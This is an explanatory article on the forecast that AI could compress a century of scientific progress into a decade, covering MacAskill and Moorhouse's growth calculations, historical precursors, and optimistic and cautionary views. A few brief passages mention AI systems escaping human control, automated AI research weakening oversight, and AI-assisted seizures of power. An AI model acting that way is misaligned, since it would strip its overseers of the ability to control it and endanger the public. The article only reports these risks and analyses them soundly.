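# A century of scientific progress in a decade: the claim that AI could compress decades of research into years

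## What the claim says

"A century in a decade" is the forecast that once AI systems can do the work of human researchers, science and technology will advance about as far in ten years as they otherwise would in a hundred. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, and Fin Moorhouse gave the forecast its best-known form in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). The paper comes from Forethought, a research centre that studies how societies could prepare for advanced AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine all the science and technology they would expect by 2125, if progress kept to roughly the pace of the last hundred years, arriving within ten years instead. They think this is more likely than not, provided that developers keep scaling up AI and do not agree to slow down.

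One measure of this acceleration is the speed-up factor, the number of years of progress at the ordinary pace that researchers achieve per calendar year. A century in a decade is a factor of ten. In a March 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, MacAskill said that the decade might bring many centuries of development, or even a thousand years, which would be a factor of a hundred. According to EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress* (2026), Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that a single year of AI-assisted work could rival 100 to 1,000 years of progress.

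### The last century at ten times the speed

To illustrate the pace, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the decade after 1925, so that every interval shrinks to a tenth. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, starts that October, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. As the European empires dissolve, thirty new states with written constitutions form within a year. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. The first moon landing follows in mid-1929.

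If everything had run ten times faster, including human thought, history would have taken the same course in a tenth of the time. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that some things would not speed up. People would still need as many hours to learn, talk and think through a problem, and many institutions would keep to their usual timetables. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for instance, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the agency has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

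MacAskill and Moorhouse call this asymmetric acceleration. They also illustrate it by imagining that the past century's technology had arrived on its actual dates, but that everyone had been awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. People would have had a tenth of the time to deal with the same inventions. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations during the Cuban missile crisis, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, the decision would probably have been quite different and far riskier.

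MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that the paper does not call this acceleration better or worse than slower progress, though he personally expects it to be too fast and recommends slowing it.

The replay also covers more than the forecast it illustrates. It speeds up wars, decolonisation and the founding of the United Nations along with the transistor, whereas the forecast is only about knowledge and technology. How much else would follow is a separate question that depends on what one counts as progress.

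### Discoveries, usable technology and changed lives

MacAskill and Moorhouse use "technological progress" very broadly, to include new technologies, feats of engineering, scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances. A tenfold speed-up could therefore mean a speed-up in any of these, and one could speed up without the others.

The claim could mean more discoveries, such as theorems, protein structures and candidate drugs. Large speedups are easiest to reach in this sense, because much of the work can be done by thinking and computing. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is an extreme case. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have taken 80 years to yield what AlphaFold yielded in one, but medicine did not advance by 80 years in that year. They note that experiments also reveal properties of a protein that the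 predictions leave out.

A century of progress could also mean more usable technology, meaning products that work, have been tested and can be manufactured. The gap between a discovery and a product is widest in medicine, as even the boldest forecasters concede. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that AI might invent hundreds or thousands of amazing drugs, which would still have to go through human trials and regulatory review. EconoTimes reported a similar view from Altman, that researchers might find a drug candidate within weeks, but trials, manufacturing and approval would still come before treatment.

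Finally, it could mean more change in the way people live and work. For that, people and firms have to adopt the technology, and often reorganise themselves around it. To benefit from electricity, for example, factory owners had to change their organisations and business models as well as install motors. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan separates invention, innovation (turning a method into products) and diffusion, and argues that each stage has its own speed limits. He cites figures from early in the spread of generative AI, when perhaps 40% of American adults were using it but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. He and Sayash Kapoor conclude in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, and that many causal steps lie between a more capable system and any effect on society.

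MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim is mostly about the stage between discoveries and usable technology, and it concerns average progress across fields. They write that even with no progress at all in medicine or high-energy particle physics, enough progress in mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and fields that rely on simulation could still add up to a century's worth.

### When the ten years would begin

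The forecast depends on AI becoming able to substitute for human researchers across nearly all the thinking that research requires. The ten years begin when that happens, so they may not have started yet. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse thought AI would likely reach that point within two decades, and possibly well within one. In its short summary of the paper, Forethought says the acceleration "may well begin before the decade is out".

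Whether AI will soon replace researchers and how much progress would speed up if it did are separate questions. A reader can doubt that AI will replace researchers soon and still accept that a century of progress in a decade would follow if it did. It is just as consistent to think that AI might take over most of the thinking in research within a few years but speed up progress only two- or threefold, because experiments would still take as long as they do now. Evidence about the abilities of current AI systems helps answer the first question, while the answer to the second depends more on how research works.

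*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of AI researchers, asked about a similar but conditional claim: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent put the chance that this argument was broadly correct in the 41 to 60% band. The survey also asked about a dramatic increase in the pace of technological progress after the arrival of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was a 20% chance within two years of that point and an 80% chance within thirty. These answers had barely changed since a first survey in 2016. A ten-year window falls between the two periods respondents considered.

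### Research effort and its diminishing returns

The reasoning behind the figure of ten uses a few terms from the economics of growth. Research effort is the total thinking work, human and AI, that goes into research at a given time. To compare AI with human work, MacAskill and Moorhouse count it in what may be called researcher-equivalents. One researcher-equivalent is the amount of AI work that contributes as much as one human researcher working remotely, which excludes physical tasks such as handling a pipette or repairing an instrument. Research parity is the point at which AI systems together contribute as much as all human researchers, of whom there are roughly ten million. Total research effort is then twice what people alone would supply.

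The results of research are harder to count, so economists often use total factor productivity (TFP), which is economic output per unit of labour and capital combined. If a bakery uses a better method to make more bread with the same ovens and hours of work, its TFP has risen. Across a whole economy, TFP growth is the part of economic growth that extra workers and machines cannot explain, and it roughly measures improvement in technology.

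MacAskill and Moorhouse take 1.25% a year as the ordinary rate of TFP growth. Over a century, that compounds to a little under three and a half times the starting level. Reaching that level in ten years would take growth of about 13% a year. In using the ordinary rate, they also assume that the number of researchers keeps growing by 4% a year. Human population growth is about 1% a year and falling, so it cannot support that indefinitely, and a real century without AI might bring less progress than they assume.

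Progress does not speed up in proportion to the number of researchers. One reason is that people find the easier ideas first, so each further step takes more effort, a pattern economists call fishing out. The standard evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which treats economic growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth that each researcher generates. It found that US research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or by 4.3% a year, while the growth rate of total factor productivity had stayed roughly constant or fallen by a factor of less than two. Research productivity had therefore dropped by a factor of 41.

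Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in particular technologies. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and research productivity also declined in seed yields and in the treatment of cancer and heart disease. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the economy-wide result as worldwide, but the data are American. The measure of research effort is also crude. Bloom and colleagues divided national investment in intellectual property, which includes some spending on software, music, books and films, by the earnings of college-educated men to get the number of researchers the money could have hired.

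The other source of diminishing returns is "stepping on toes": when many people work on related problems at once, some duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that a hundred times as much research effort would speed up research about thirtyfold. On the same assumption, research parity, which only doubles total effort, would speed it up about 1.7 times, far short of tenfold. For the claim to hold, research effort would have to keep multiplying for years after parity, fast enough to make up for both the duplication and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

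Not all economists accept that ideas have become harder to find. An essay published by the OECD, an association of mostly rich countries, shows how much the answer depends on the way research productivity is measured. Between 1980 and 2008, the amount of American agricultural research stayed roughly constant, and corn yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year. Researchers were therefore about as productive in absolute terms throughout, but annual growth in percentage terms, the measure Bloom and colleagues use, slowed from 1.5% to 1%.

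Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, make a more direct challenge, using patent records for all US firms. Patents per dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017. At the start of the period, a firm that raised its research spending by 10% could expect about 2.6% more patents, and by the end about 4.8% more. The link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker did not weaken. Growth from everything else declined. Patents cover only some ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, and the ideas that firms never patent may have become scarcer. If the result holds more widely, AI researchers would have less trouble finding new ideas than MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast allows for, but a large increase in new ideas might do less for the economy than the same ideas would once have done.

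### Positions on the claim

Writers who defend a factor of about ten argue for it in different ways. MacAskill and Moorhouse project how fast research effort would grow after parity, then use the result in an equation that allows for both kinds of diminishing returns. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, starts from what limits research in biology and medicine. Critics who expect a much smaller speed-up point to the slowest steps in research, such as experiments, clinical trials and building equipment, which extra thinking may do little to shorten. Others object to the phrase itself because they doubt that science advances by accumulating a quantity that could be produced ten times faster. Much of the dispute is about how to measure a century of progress, how much research has to happen in sequence, and which fields could move first. AI's record in science so far,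 and how far it still is from replacing researchers, are relevant to whether and when the ten years would start.

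## Who makes the claim and what they use it to argue

The idea behind "a century in a decade" is about sixty years old, and writers have drawn both hope and alarm from it since the start. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because those activities include designing machines, it could design a better one. Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the twentieth century ended.

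In his argument, Good gave no figure for how much faster science would go. Neither did Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who quoted the passage, including its condition, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge expected progress to become "much more rapid" once something more intelligent than people was driving it, and he used the word "singularity" for the point at which existing models of the future stop working.

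### Kurzweil's twenty thousand years

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) predicted in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that the twenty-first century would bring "on the order of twenty thousand years of progress", measured at the 2001 pace, and that a century's worth would take 25 calendar years.

Both figures assume that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade. Counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end reproduces them. The first decade then yields 20 years of progress, the second 40, the third 80 and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. The first 100 years of progress take 25 years. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the century's total is nearer 15,000 years of progress, and the first 100 take about 30 years. In *Reinventing humanity*, a later restatement, Kurzweil added that the whole twentieth century had achieved only about 20 years of progress at the rate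 of the year 2000.

The doubling is hard to defend for technology as a whole. Kurzweil's most detailed evidence comes from computing. He plotted the computing speed per $1,000 of 49 machines built across the twentieth century, and found that it doubled every three years at first and every year by the end. Bloom and colleagues found that American TFP growth has not risen since the 1930s. If it had doubled every decade for seventy years, it would have become 128 times as high.

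People who make the claim today mostly don't rely on Kurzweil's law. They argue that progress will jump once AI can do the work of researchers, which could happen even if science has been slowing down until then. Several of them start by arguing that science has slowed, and present AI as the solution.

Kurzweil was already using the estimate in an argument about the dangers of new technologies. Bill Joy, a prominent computer scientist, had warned in *Wired* magazine about self-replicating machines and other new technologies, and wanted researchers to give some of them up. At a panel discussion, a Nobel laureate dismissed the worry, saying such machines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil replied that this was a fair estimate at the current rate of progress, but that a hundred years of progress at that rate would take only 25. He agreed with Joy about what was possible but rejected his proposal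 to give up some technologies.

### Automated science and explosive growth

The current version of the claim took shape in 2021 among people who study the risks of AI. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds such work, wanted to forecast when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution had. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, he proposed looking for a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement" (PASTA), meaning AI systems that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. This made the ability to do research a more important sign to watch for than conversation or general cleverness, but the definition did not specify how large the speed-up would be.

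In a 2021 report, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the same foundation, asked whether advanced AI could make the world economy grow by 30% a year, about ten times its recent rate. He argued that for most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This feedback loop ended when richer families stopped having more children. AI could restore it, because an economy can turn extra output into extra AI workers. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply much the same reasoning to research in their forecast, and Davidson now works with them at Forethought.

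### The promise of cures and growth

Dario Amodei made the best-known optimistic version of the claim in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works on its own for days or weeks and runs in millions of copies. Once it exists, he expects biologists and doctors to make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He expects that progress to include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminating most cancers and perhaps doubling the human lifespan. He bases this forecast on what slows progress in biology, and he makes no similar numerical forecast for science as a whole.

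Amodei attaches conditions to the promise that others tend to omit when they repeat it. He describes a world in which "everything goes right" and says that everything in the essay could easily be wrong. The five to ten years begin only when powerful AI arrives. He is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years but "very skeptical" of a hundred years in one. Lockwood quotes and endorses this passage in published notes on the essay.

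In 2026, EconoTimes reported, Sam Altman forecast 100 to 1,000 years of progress in a single year. Even the low end of that range is beyond what Amodei finds credible. Altman had been less exact in a June 2025 blog post, where he wrote of doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, usually talks about the results he expects. In April 2025 he told *60 Minutes* that an end to all disease might be within reach in about a decade. That August he told the *Guardian* that AI's effect would be ten times as large as the Industrial Revolution's and perhaps ten times as fast. In February 2026 Manyika and Hassabis (2026), both executives at Google, made the case for AI in science in the business magazine *Fortune*.

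Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, presented the idea to finance ministries and central banks in the Per Jacobsson lecture, at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok on 17 October 2026. He said that "the singularity is here" and that science as a whole would speed up in the coming years (Clark, 2026, published in his newsletter as *Import AI 477*). He described a fall in research productivity, then listed signs that AI was reversing it: solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, and AI systems operating laboratory equipment. He added that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. Code output measures activity, though, and discoveries need not rise in proportion to it.

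Clark said in the lecture that the world's roughly ten million researchers might one day work alongside a billion virtual scientists, according to the Chinese outlet Zimubang in *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026). The Chinese news agency Cailian Press, in *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026), reported from the same lecture an internal Anthropic forecast that AI could raise American output from a little over $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030 if the technology keeps improving. Clark conceded that this sounded exaggerated. The forecast implies growth of about 10% a year, several times the usual rate. That is still slower than the growth MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate for a century of progress in a decade, which would take TFP growth of about 13% a year, before counting any extra workers or machines.

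Noah Smith, an economist who writes a widely read newsletter, is hopeful but gives no speed-up factor. In *A golden age of science is coming*, Smith (2026) says it is far too early to tell how much AI will raise TFP growth, but expects the next few decades to be an amazing time for science. He argues that AI removes two limits on research. The first is the supply of able people. He cites an estimate by the economists Ekerdt and Wu that the expansion of American research lowered the average ability of researchers by 37 to 53%, because the field drew in less talented people. With AI, he argues, developers can add researchers by running more copies, without this loss of ability. The second limit is the time people need to learn what others have already discovered, which grows as knowledge does. Smith also allows that AI might eventually meet diminishing returns of its own.

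### The warning

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the speed of AI-driven progress makes preparation urgent. They list "grand challenges" that could arrive within the same few years, including new weapons, AI-assisted seizures of power, the legal standing of digital minds and the division of resources in space. Governments took decades to build rules around nuclear weapons and would now have much less time for several problems of that size. MacAskill and Moorhouse think some of this work cannot wait until AI is able to help, because some decisions will come before then or will determine who controls the AI.

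In January 2026, Amodei wrote a companion essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, about what could go wrong. He discusses AI systems that escape control, people who use AI to make biological weapons, governments that use it to entrench themselves, and the loss of jobs. He then supposes that humanity has dealt with all of these and is enjoying the century of progress in a decade that he presented as a prize in 2024. Even then, he writes, the pace could bring new problems, such as rapid changes to human biology or people losing their sense of purpose.

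In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and 20 colleagues (2026) consider what would happen if AI took over AI research and compressed years of advances in AI into months. They think this could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, but could also let dangerous technologies develop faster than the protections against them, weaken human control over AI, and give one state or company an overwhelming lead. They want governments to make AI companies report how far they have automated their own research, to develop ways of steering or restraining the process, and to prepare society for its effects.

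Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in its summary that by 2030 progress in AI could slow down, continue at its current rate or "accelerate dramatically". They say it might accelerate because AI begins to speed up AI research. They make no policy recommendations. More than a hundred experts contributed, including people who disagree sharply about the pace of change, such as Davidson and the sceptics Narayanan and Kapoor.

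### A government goal of twice the productivity

The American government has set a much smaller target. President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, with the stated goal of doubling the productivity of American research within a decade. The Department of Energy is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI. If productivity doubled steadily over the decade and research effort stayed the same, the ten years would bring 14 or 15 years' worth of progress. The table converts the main forecasts and this goal to the same scale.

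| Speaker or programme | Year | Forecast or goal | Average speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2001 | A century of progress in 25 years | 4 |
| Amodei | 2024 | 50 to 100 years of biology and medicine in 5 to 10 | About 10 |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | 2025 | A century of progress in a decade | 10 |
| Genesis Mission | 2025 | Twice the research productivity within a decade | About 1.4 to 1.5 |
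| Altman | 2026 | 100 to 1,000 years of progress in one year | 100 to 1,000 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the programme, because officials choose a target that they hope to reach with tools they can already buy or build, while the larger forecasts assume AI that replaces researchers. Doubling is also an ambitious aim, since American research productivity has halved about every 13 years since the 1930s by Bloom and colleagues' measure. Still, officials and company leaders talk about AI and science in the same terms, so a reader could easily miss that their numbers differ by a factor of seven or more.

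### How one premise leads to opposite conclusions

Whether faster research seems good or bad depends on what one assumes will happen to the results. Hopeful writers assume that people will keep control of the AI and that institutions will get discoveries to patients and customers. Amodei states the first assumption openly when he lists what could slow progress. He supposes there that the AI is "aligned", meaning that it has the aims its makers intended, and leaves the other case to the discussion of risks. Walker objects to the second assumption in *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, arguing that faster discovery depends on institutions as well as intelligence. Amodei mentions clinical trial rules and people's reluctance to change their habits, but he expects intelligence to get around such obstacles over time.

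By contrast, writers who use the claim as a warning assume that institutions will stay slow while technology speeds up. In that case slow regulators endanger everyone, whereas in the hopeful account they mainly delay cures. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient.

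The example also suggests that the warning could come true with less acceleration than the promise would require. If AI sped up design tenfold while trials, factories and hospitals stayed the same, patients would see little of the gain, but the number of dangerous designs could still rise. Evidence that experiments and trials will hold science back therefore counts against the promised cures more than against the fear of misuse. It does count against some other fears, because a new weapon that needs years of testing and a large industry to build would arrive slowly, and governments would have time to notice. Chan and colleagues accept that even superhuman AI might not accelerate technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

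People who forecast cures usually don't account for the accidents or attacks that the same decade might bring. Writers who recommend slowing down, as MacAskill does, seldom estimate how many people would die waiting for treatments that could have come sooner. They may also underrate how much AI could help people make decisions. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that AI might greatly improve human decision-making and coordination, and if that happened early enough, the gap between fast technology and slow government would narrow.

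The same person can hold both conclusions without contradiction. Earlier in 2026, Smith wrote in *Superintelligence is already here, today* that AI would revolutionise science and might take control of the planet. Clark told the Bangkok audience to expect great wealth and potentially great peril, but he concentrated on the wealth and promised to write about the risks later.

### Interests behind the claim

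Company leaders have an obvious reason to predict a century of progress, because investors who believe it will pay more for their companies' shares and governments may be readier to grant land and electricity for data centres. When Clark spoke, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Cailian Press noted that the company's expected valuation had recently slipped from about $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion, and Zimubang put Clark's fortune at $15.5 billion. Clark also suggested that more countries could take part in the AI revolution by helping to build computing capacity, which companies like Anthropic need.

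Warnings can serve a company as well. A company that says its product might endanger civilisation is also saying that the product is powerful, and strict rules are easier for a rich company to follow than for a new competitor. But if praise and alarm both count as advertising, nothing an executive says could count as candid. In Bangkok, Clark called for "extraordinary" and strict international rules, which could cost Anthropic money and delay its products.

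Amodei said Anthropic had said little about AI's benefits partly to avoid seeming like a propagandist, and he thought it "bad for your soul" to spend too much time promoting your own investments. Clark described himself as both a narrator of AI's development and one of the people causing it, and said he was trying to be clear about his own culpability. These admissions help an audience weigh the forecast, but they add no evidence for it.

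People who warn about rapid AI progress have different interests. MacAskill helped found effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members work on risks from AI. Forethought's research matters most if something like an intelligence explosion is coming, and its donors presumably give because they think one is. Officials behind the Genesis Mission have a budget to defend and want to outcompete China. Critics of the forecast have their own books and newsletters to promote. Smith has no AI company to promote, but several of his examples of faster science are announcements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so his outside view relies partly on the companies' own evidence.

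The number of people making the claim can also mislead, because many of them are connected to one another. Clark and Davidson are among Chan's co-authors, as are Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. Their agreement may reflect long study of the same question, but it is weaker support than agreement among the same number of people who had investigated it separately.

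A financial interest in the claim doesn't make it false. Good, Vinge and Kurzweil set out the main idea long before companies could use it to attract investors. Company insiders are also the people most likely to know, since they use models that the public has not seen, and Chan and colleagues point out that much of the relevant data exists only inside the companies. But a financial interest is a reason to ask how an estimate was calculated. MacAskill and Moorhouse have published their calculations, so anyone who doubts a growth rate can substitute another and see what changes. Clark's $44 trillion figure comes from an internal company model, so outsiders have much less information with which to check it.

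## The estimate from growing numbers of AI researchers

MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast rests on a projection of AI research effort and an equation that converts that effort into technological progress. Most of the mathematics is in the footnotes of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, and a reader can redo it with a calculator.

### How fast AI research effort grows

Developers train an AI model by using very large computations to adjust it until it performs well. Running the finished model is called inference, and each running copy can work on a different task. The number of AI researchers therefore depends on how many copies the world's computers can run at once.

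MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the number of AI researchers could grow about 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year while the hardware available for inference grows about 2.5-fold. A company that can run 1,000 copies of a model this year could run 10,000 on the same machines next year, or 25,000 with 2.5 times as many machines.

The main evidence given for the tenfold figure is the falling price of using AI models. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 to process a million tokens (fragments of words) with GPT-3.5. By early 2025, a smaller model that scored better on a broad test of knowledge cost about $0.04 for the same amount, a 500-fold fall in under three years. But part of that fall came from cheaper chips, and the 2.5-fold growth in hardware already includes some of the same improvement.

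MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue from trends in training. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together, these amount to a gain of more than tenfold a year. They assume that a tenfold gain in training efficiency also cuts the computation needed to run a model about tenfold. A study of a simple board game supports this assumption, but a footnote gives a calculation for language models in which running efficiency improves only with the square root of training efficiency. A tenfold gain in training would then make models only about three times more efficient to run, and AI research effort would grow about eightfold a year instead of 25-fold.

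Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) give a more recent estimate, which falls between the two, in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind. They multiply the yearly gains from better chips (1.5-fold), more spending on hardware (2.5-fold) and better algorithms (threefold), and round the result down to tenfold a year, which they call conservative. The prices that AI companies charge for a fixed level of performance have fallen faster than algorithms have improved, by five- to thirteenfold a year, but Genewein and colleagues attribute some of that to competition.

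Other factors that the estimate omits would raise it. MacAskill and Moorhouse leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run. Anthropic informally estimates that these add another threefold gain a year, which would raise the yearly growth from 25-fold to 75-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse also assume that every gain goes into running more copies of the AI, although developers could run fewer, smarter ones. To show how much ability can matter, they cite a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player alive, beat a team of tens of thousands who voted on each move with advice from four world-class players.

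The estimate also depends on the assumption that research keeps a constant share of all AI use. If customers took most of the new capacity for other purposes, research effort would grow more slowly than the AI population.

### What "600 times faster" compares

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude from these figures that AI research effort is growing at least 600 times faster than human research effort. A 25-fold increase in a year is growth of 2,400%, which is 600 times the annual growth of about 4% in human research effort.

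The ratio depends on the period chosen. Over a single month, the same two trends amount to growth of 31% and 0.33%, a ratio of 94. Comparing logarithms avoids this problem because exponential growth has the same slope over any period on a logarithmic scale. The logarithm of 25 is about 82 times the logarithm of 1.04. At these rates, AI research effort doubles about every eleven weeks and human research effort about every eighteen years.

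A ratio of 82 is still very large, and neither figure is used in the rest of the calculation, which depends on how many times total research effort multiplies over the decade.

Fast growth in AI research effort adds little to total research effort while AI's share is small. Suppose AI contributes 1% as much as human researchers. After a year of 25-fold growth, it contributes 25% as much, and total effort has risen by only 28%. After another year at that rate, AI contributes about six times as much as people. Because this change is abrupt, MacAskill and Moorhouse count their decade from soon after research parity. They acknowledge that discoveries might take a few years to turn into technology, which would delay the fast decade but not prevent it.

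### From research effort to progress

Economists call an equation that relates research effort to technological progress an idea production function. MacAskill and Moorhouse use this one:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, measured by total factor productivity, and S is research effort. The constant α only sets the scale. The two exponents describe the two kinds of diminishing returns.

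Lambda (λ) accounts for the "stepping on toes" effect, in which researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume a λ of 0.75, which gives the 1.7-fold speed-up at research parity.

Beta (β) measures fishing out, and they set it at 2.4. If research effort stayed the same while the level of technology doubled, the growth rate would fall to less than a fifth of its original value. Keeping the growth rate steady through that doubling would take about nine times as much research effort.

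Bloom and colleagues assumed the first value and calculated the second to fit it. The two effects are hard to separate in the historical record because the number of researchers and the level of technology rose together. If one assumes no duplication (λ = 1), the same data give a β of 3.1. The data do constrain the ratio of λ to β. Research effort grew by about 4% a year while TFP grew by about 1.25%, and the equation gives the same TFP growth, since 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4 is 1.25%.

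### How much effort a century in a decade requires

A century of progress in ten years means a 3.5-fold rise in total factor productivity (TFP), or growth of about 13% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate the required research effort in two parts.

The growth rate has to rise tenfold. Because some research is duplicated, this takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times as much research effort. To keep the rate there while ideas become harder to find ten times as fast as usual, effort then has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%. Over ten years, that compounds to about 29-fold, so the total increase in research effort is 21.5 times 29, or roughly 620-fold.

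This shortcut gives an estimate that is a little too low because it assumes effort jumps 21.5-fold on the first day, when in practice it would build up over the decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge this and report that a numerical solution gives a required growth rate of about 100% a year. This agrees with the equation if growth starts at research parity, when total effort is already twice the human level. Doubling total effort every year from there produces about 98 years of progress in ten years. Ten doublings increase effort roughly a thousandfold, and MacAskill and Moorhouse use the round figure of 1,000 later in the paper.

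### The two scenarios

How much research effort would grow after parity depends on how much further AI could improve at that point. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a conservative and an aggressive scenario.

In the conservative scenario, electricity shortages have already stopped training runs from growing by the time parity arrives, and there is no software feedback loop in which better AI keeps finding better algorithms for AI. Algorithms still improve 2.5-fold a year and inference hardware doubles every year, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold (10^7) over the decade. In the aggressive scenario, parity arrives soon, while training runs can still grow a thousandfold, and the feedback loop does happen. Effort grows 25-fold a year, or about a hundred-trillion-fold (10^14) over the decade.

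MacAskill and Moorhouse report that in their conservative scenario, the level of technology rises to about 50 times its starting value over the decade, equal to more than 300 years of ordinary progress. Solving their equation directly gives about 33 times, or 280 years. The aggressive scenario comes to about 660 years.

Ten million times more effort therefore adds fewer than 400 years of progress. Progress in this equation rises roughly with the logarithm of effort, so the forecast holds even if the inputs are far off. If effort in the conservative scenario grew about 3,000-fold instead of ten-million-fold, the equation would still give about a century of progress. The disagreement over whether AI effort is growing eightfold or 25-fold a year therefore matters less than it first seems.

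The conservative scenario makes a generous assumption about algorithms, which become 10,000 times more efficient after parity even though training runs do not grow at all. When MacAskill and Moorhouse project progress over the coming decade without a feedback loop, they instead assume that algorithms improve in proportion to the growth of training runs. Millions of AI researchers might find such large improvements without larger training runs, but past trends offer little support for that possibility.

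If algorithms stopped improving at parity and only the hardware kept doubling, the equation would still give about 82 years of progress in the decade. Even that would take a thousandfold increase in inference hardware, in a scenario where power is already short. Companies can spread inference over far more sites than a single training run, but they would still need much more electricity or much more efficient chips.

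MacAskill and Moorhouse give two different figures for the increase in AI research effort in their conservative scenario. The table and the discussion of the equation put it at 10^7, but their summary a few paragraphs later mistakenly calls it "ten billion-fold", which is a thousand times larger. The web version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* has the same wording. The required increase is 10,000-fold, including their allowance for experiments and equipment, so the conservative scenario has a thousand times as much effort as it needs, while the summary implies a million times.

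A larger worry is that the conservative scenario applies the equation far outside the range of the evidence. Bloom and colleagues fitted it to a period in which American research effort rose 23-fold over more than eighty years, whereas the scenario has effort rising ten-million-fold in ten years. Nobody has observed how much research is duplicated at that scale, and the value of λ was an assumption even for the period they studied. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a different equation, in which researchers gradually run out of work they can do in parallel, and concede that the case is then no longer clear.

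### Adding laboratories and equipment

So far, research effort has consisted only of thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that research also needs instruments, pilot plants and people to handle them, and that extra thinking becomes less useful when these are scarce. In a footnote they replace S with a combination of thinking (C) and physical inputs (P):

S = C^0.7 × P^0.3

The exponents come from American data in which labour accounts for about 70% of research and development spending. Under this equation, which economists call a Cobb–Douglas function, doubling the amount of thinking while the laboratories stay the same raises effective research effort by about 62%.

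If physical inputs do not grow at all, raising the rate of progress tenfold takes about 80 times as much thinking instead of 21.5 times. Thinking must then also grow by 57% a year instead of 40%, which compounds to about 92-fold over a decade. Multiplying the two gives a required increase of roughly 7,400-fold. This is within the 10,000-fold increase that MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for, which is ten times their round figure of 1,000.

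Here, too, the shortcut makes the forecast look easier to achieve than it is. If effort grows smoothly from parity, the equation requires about a 34,000-fold increase in thinking, which exceeds the allowance. The conservative scenario still supplies about 300 times that increase.

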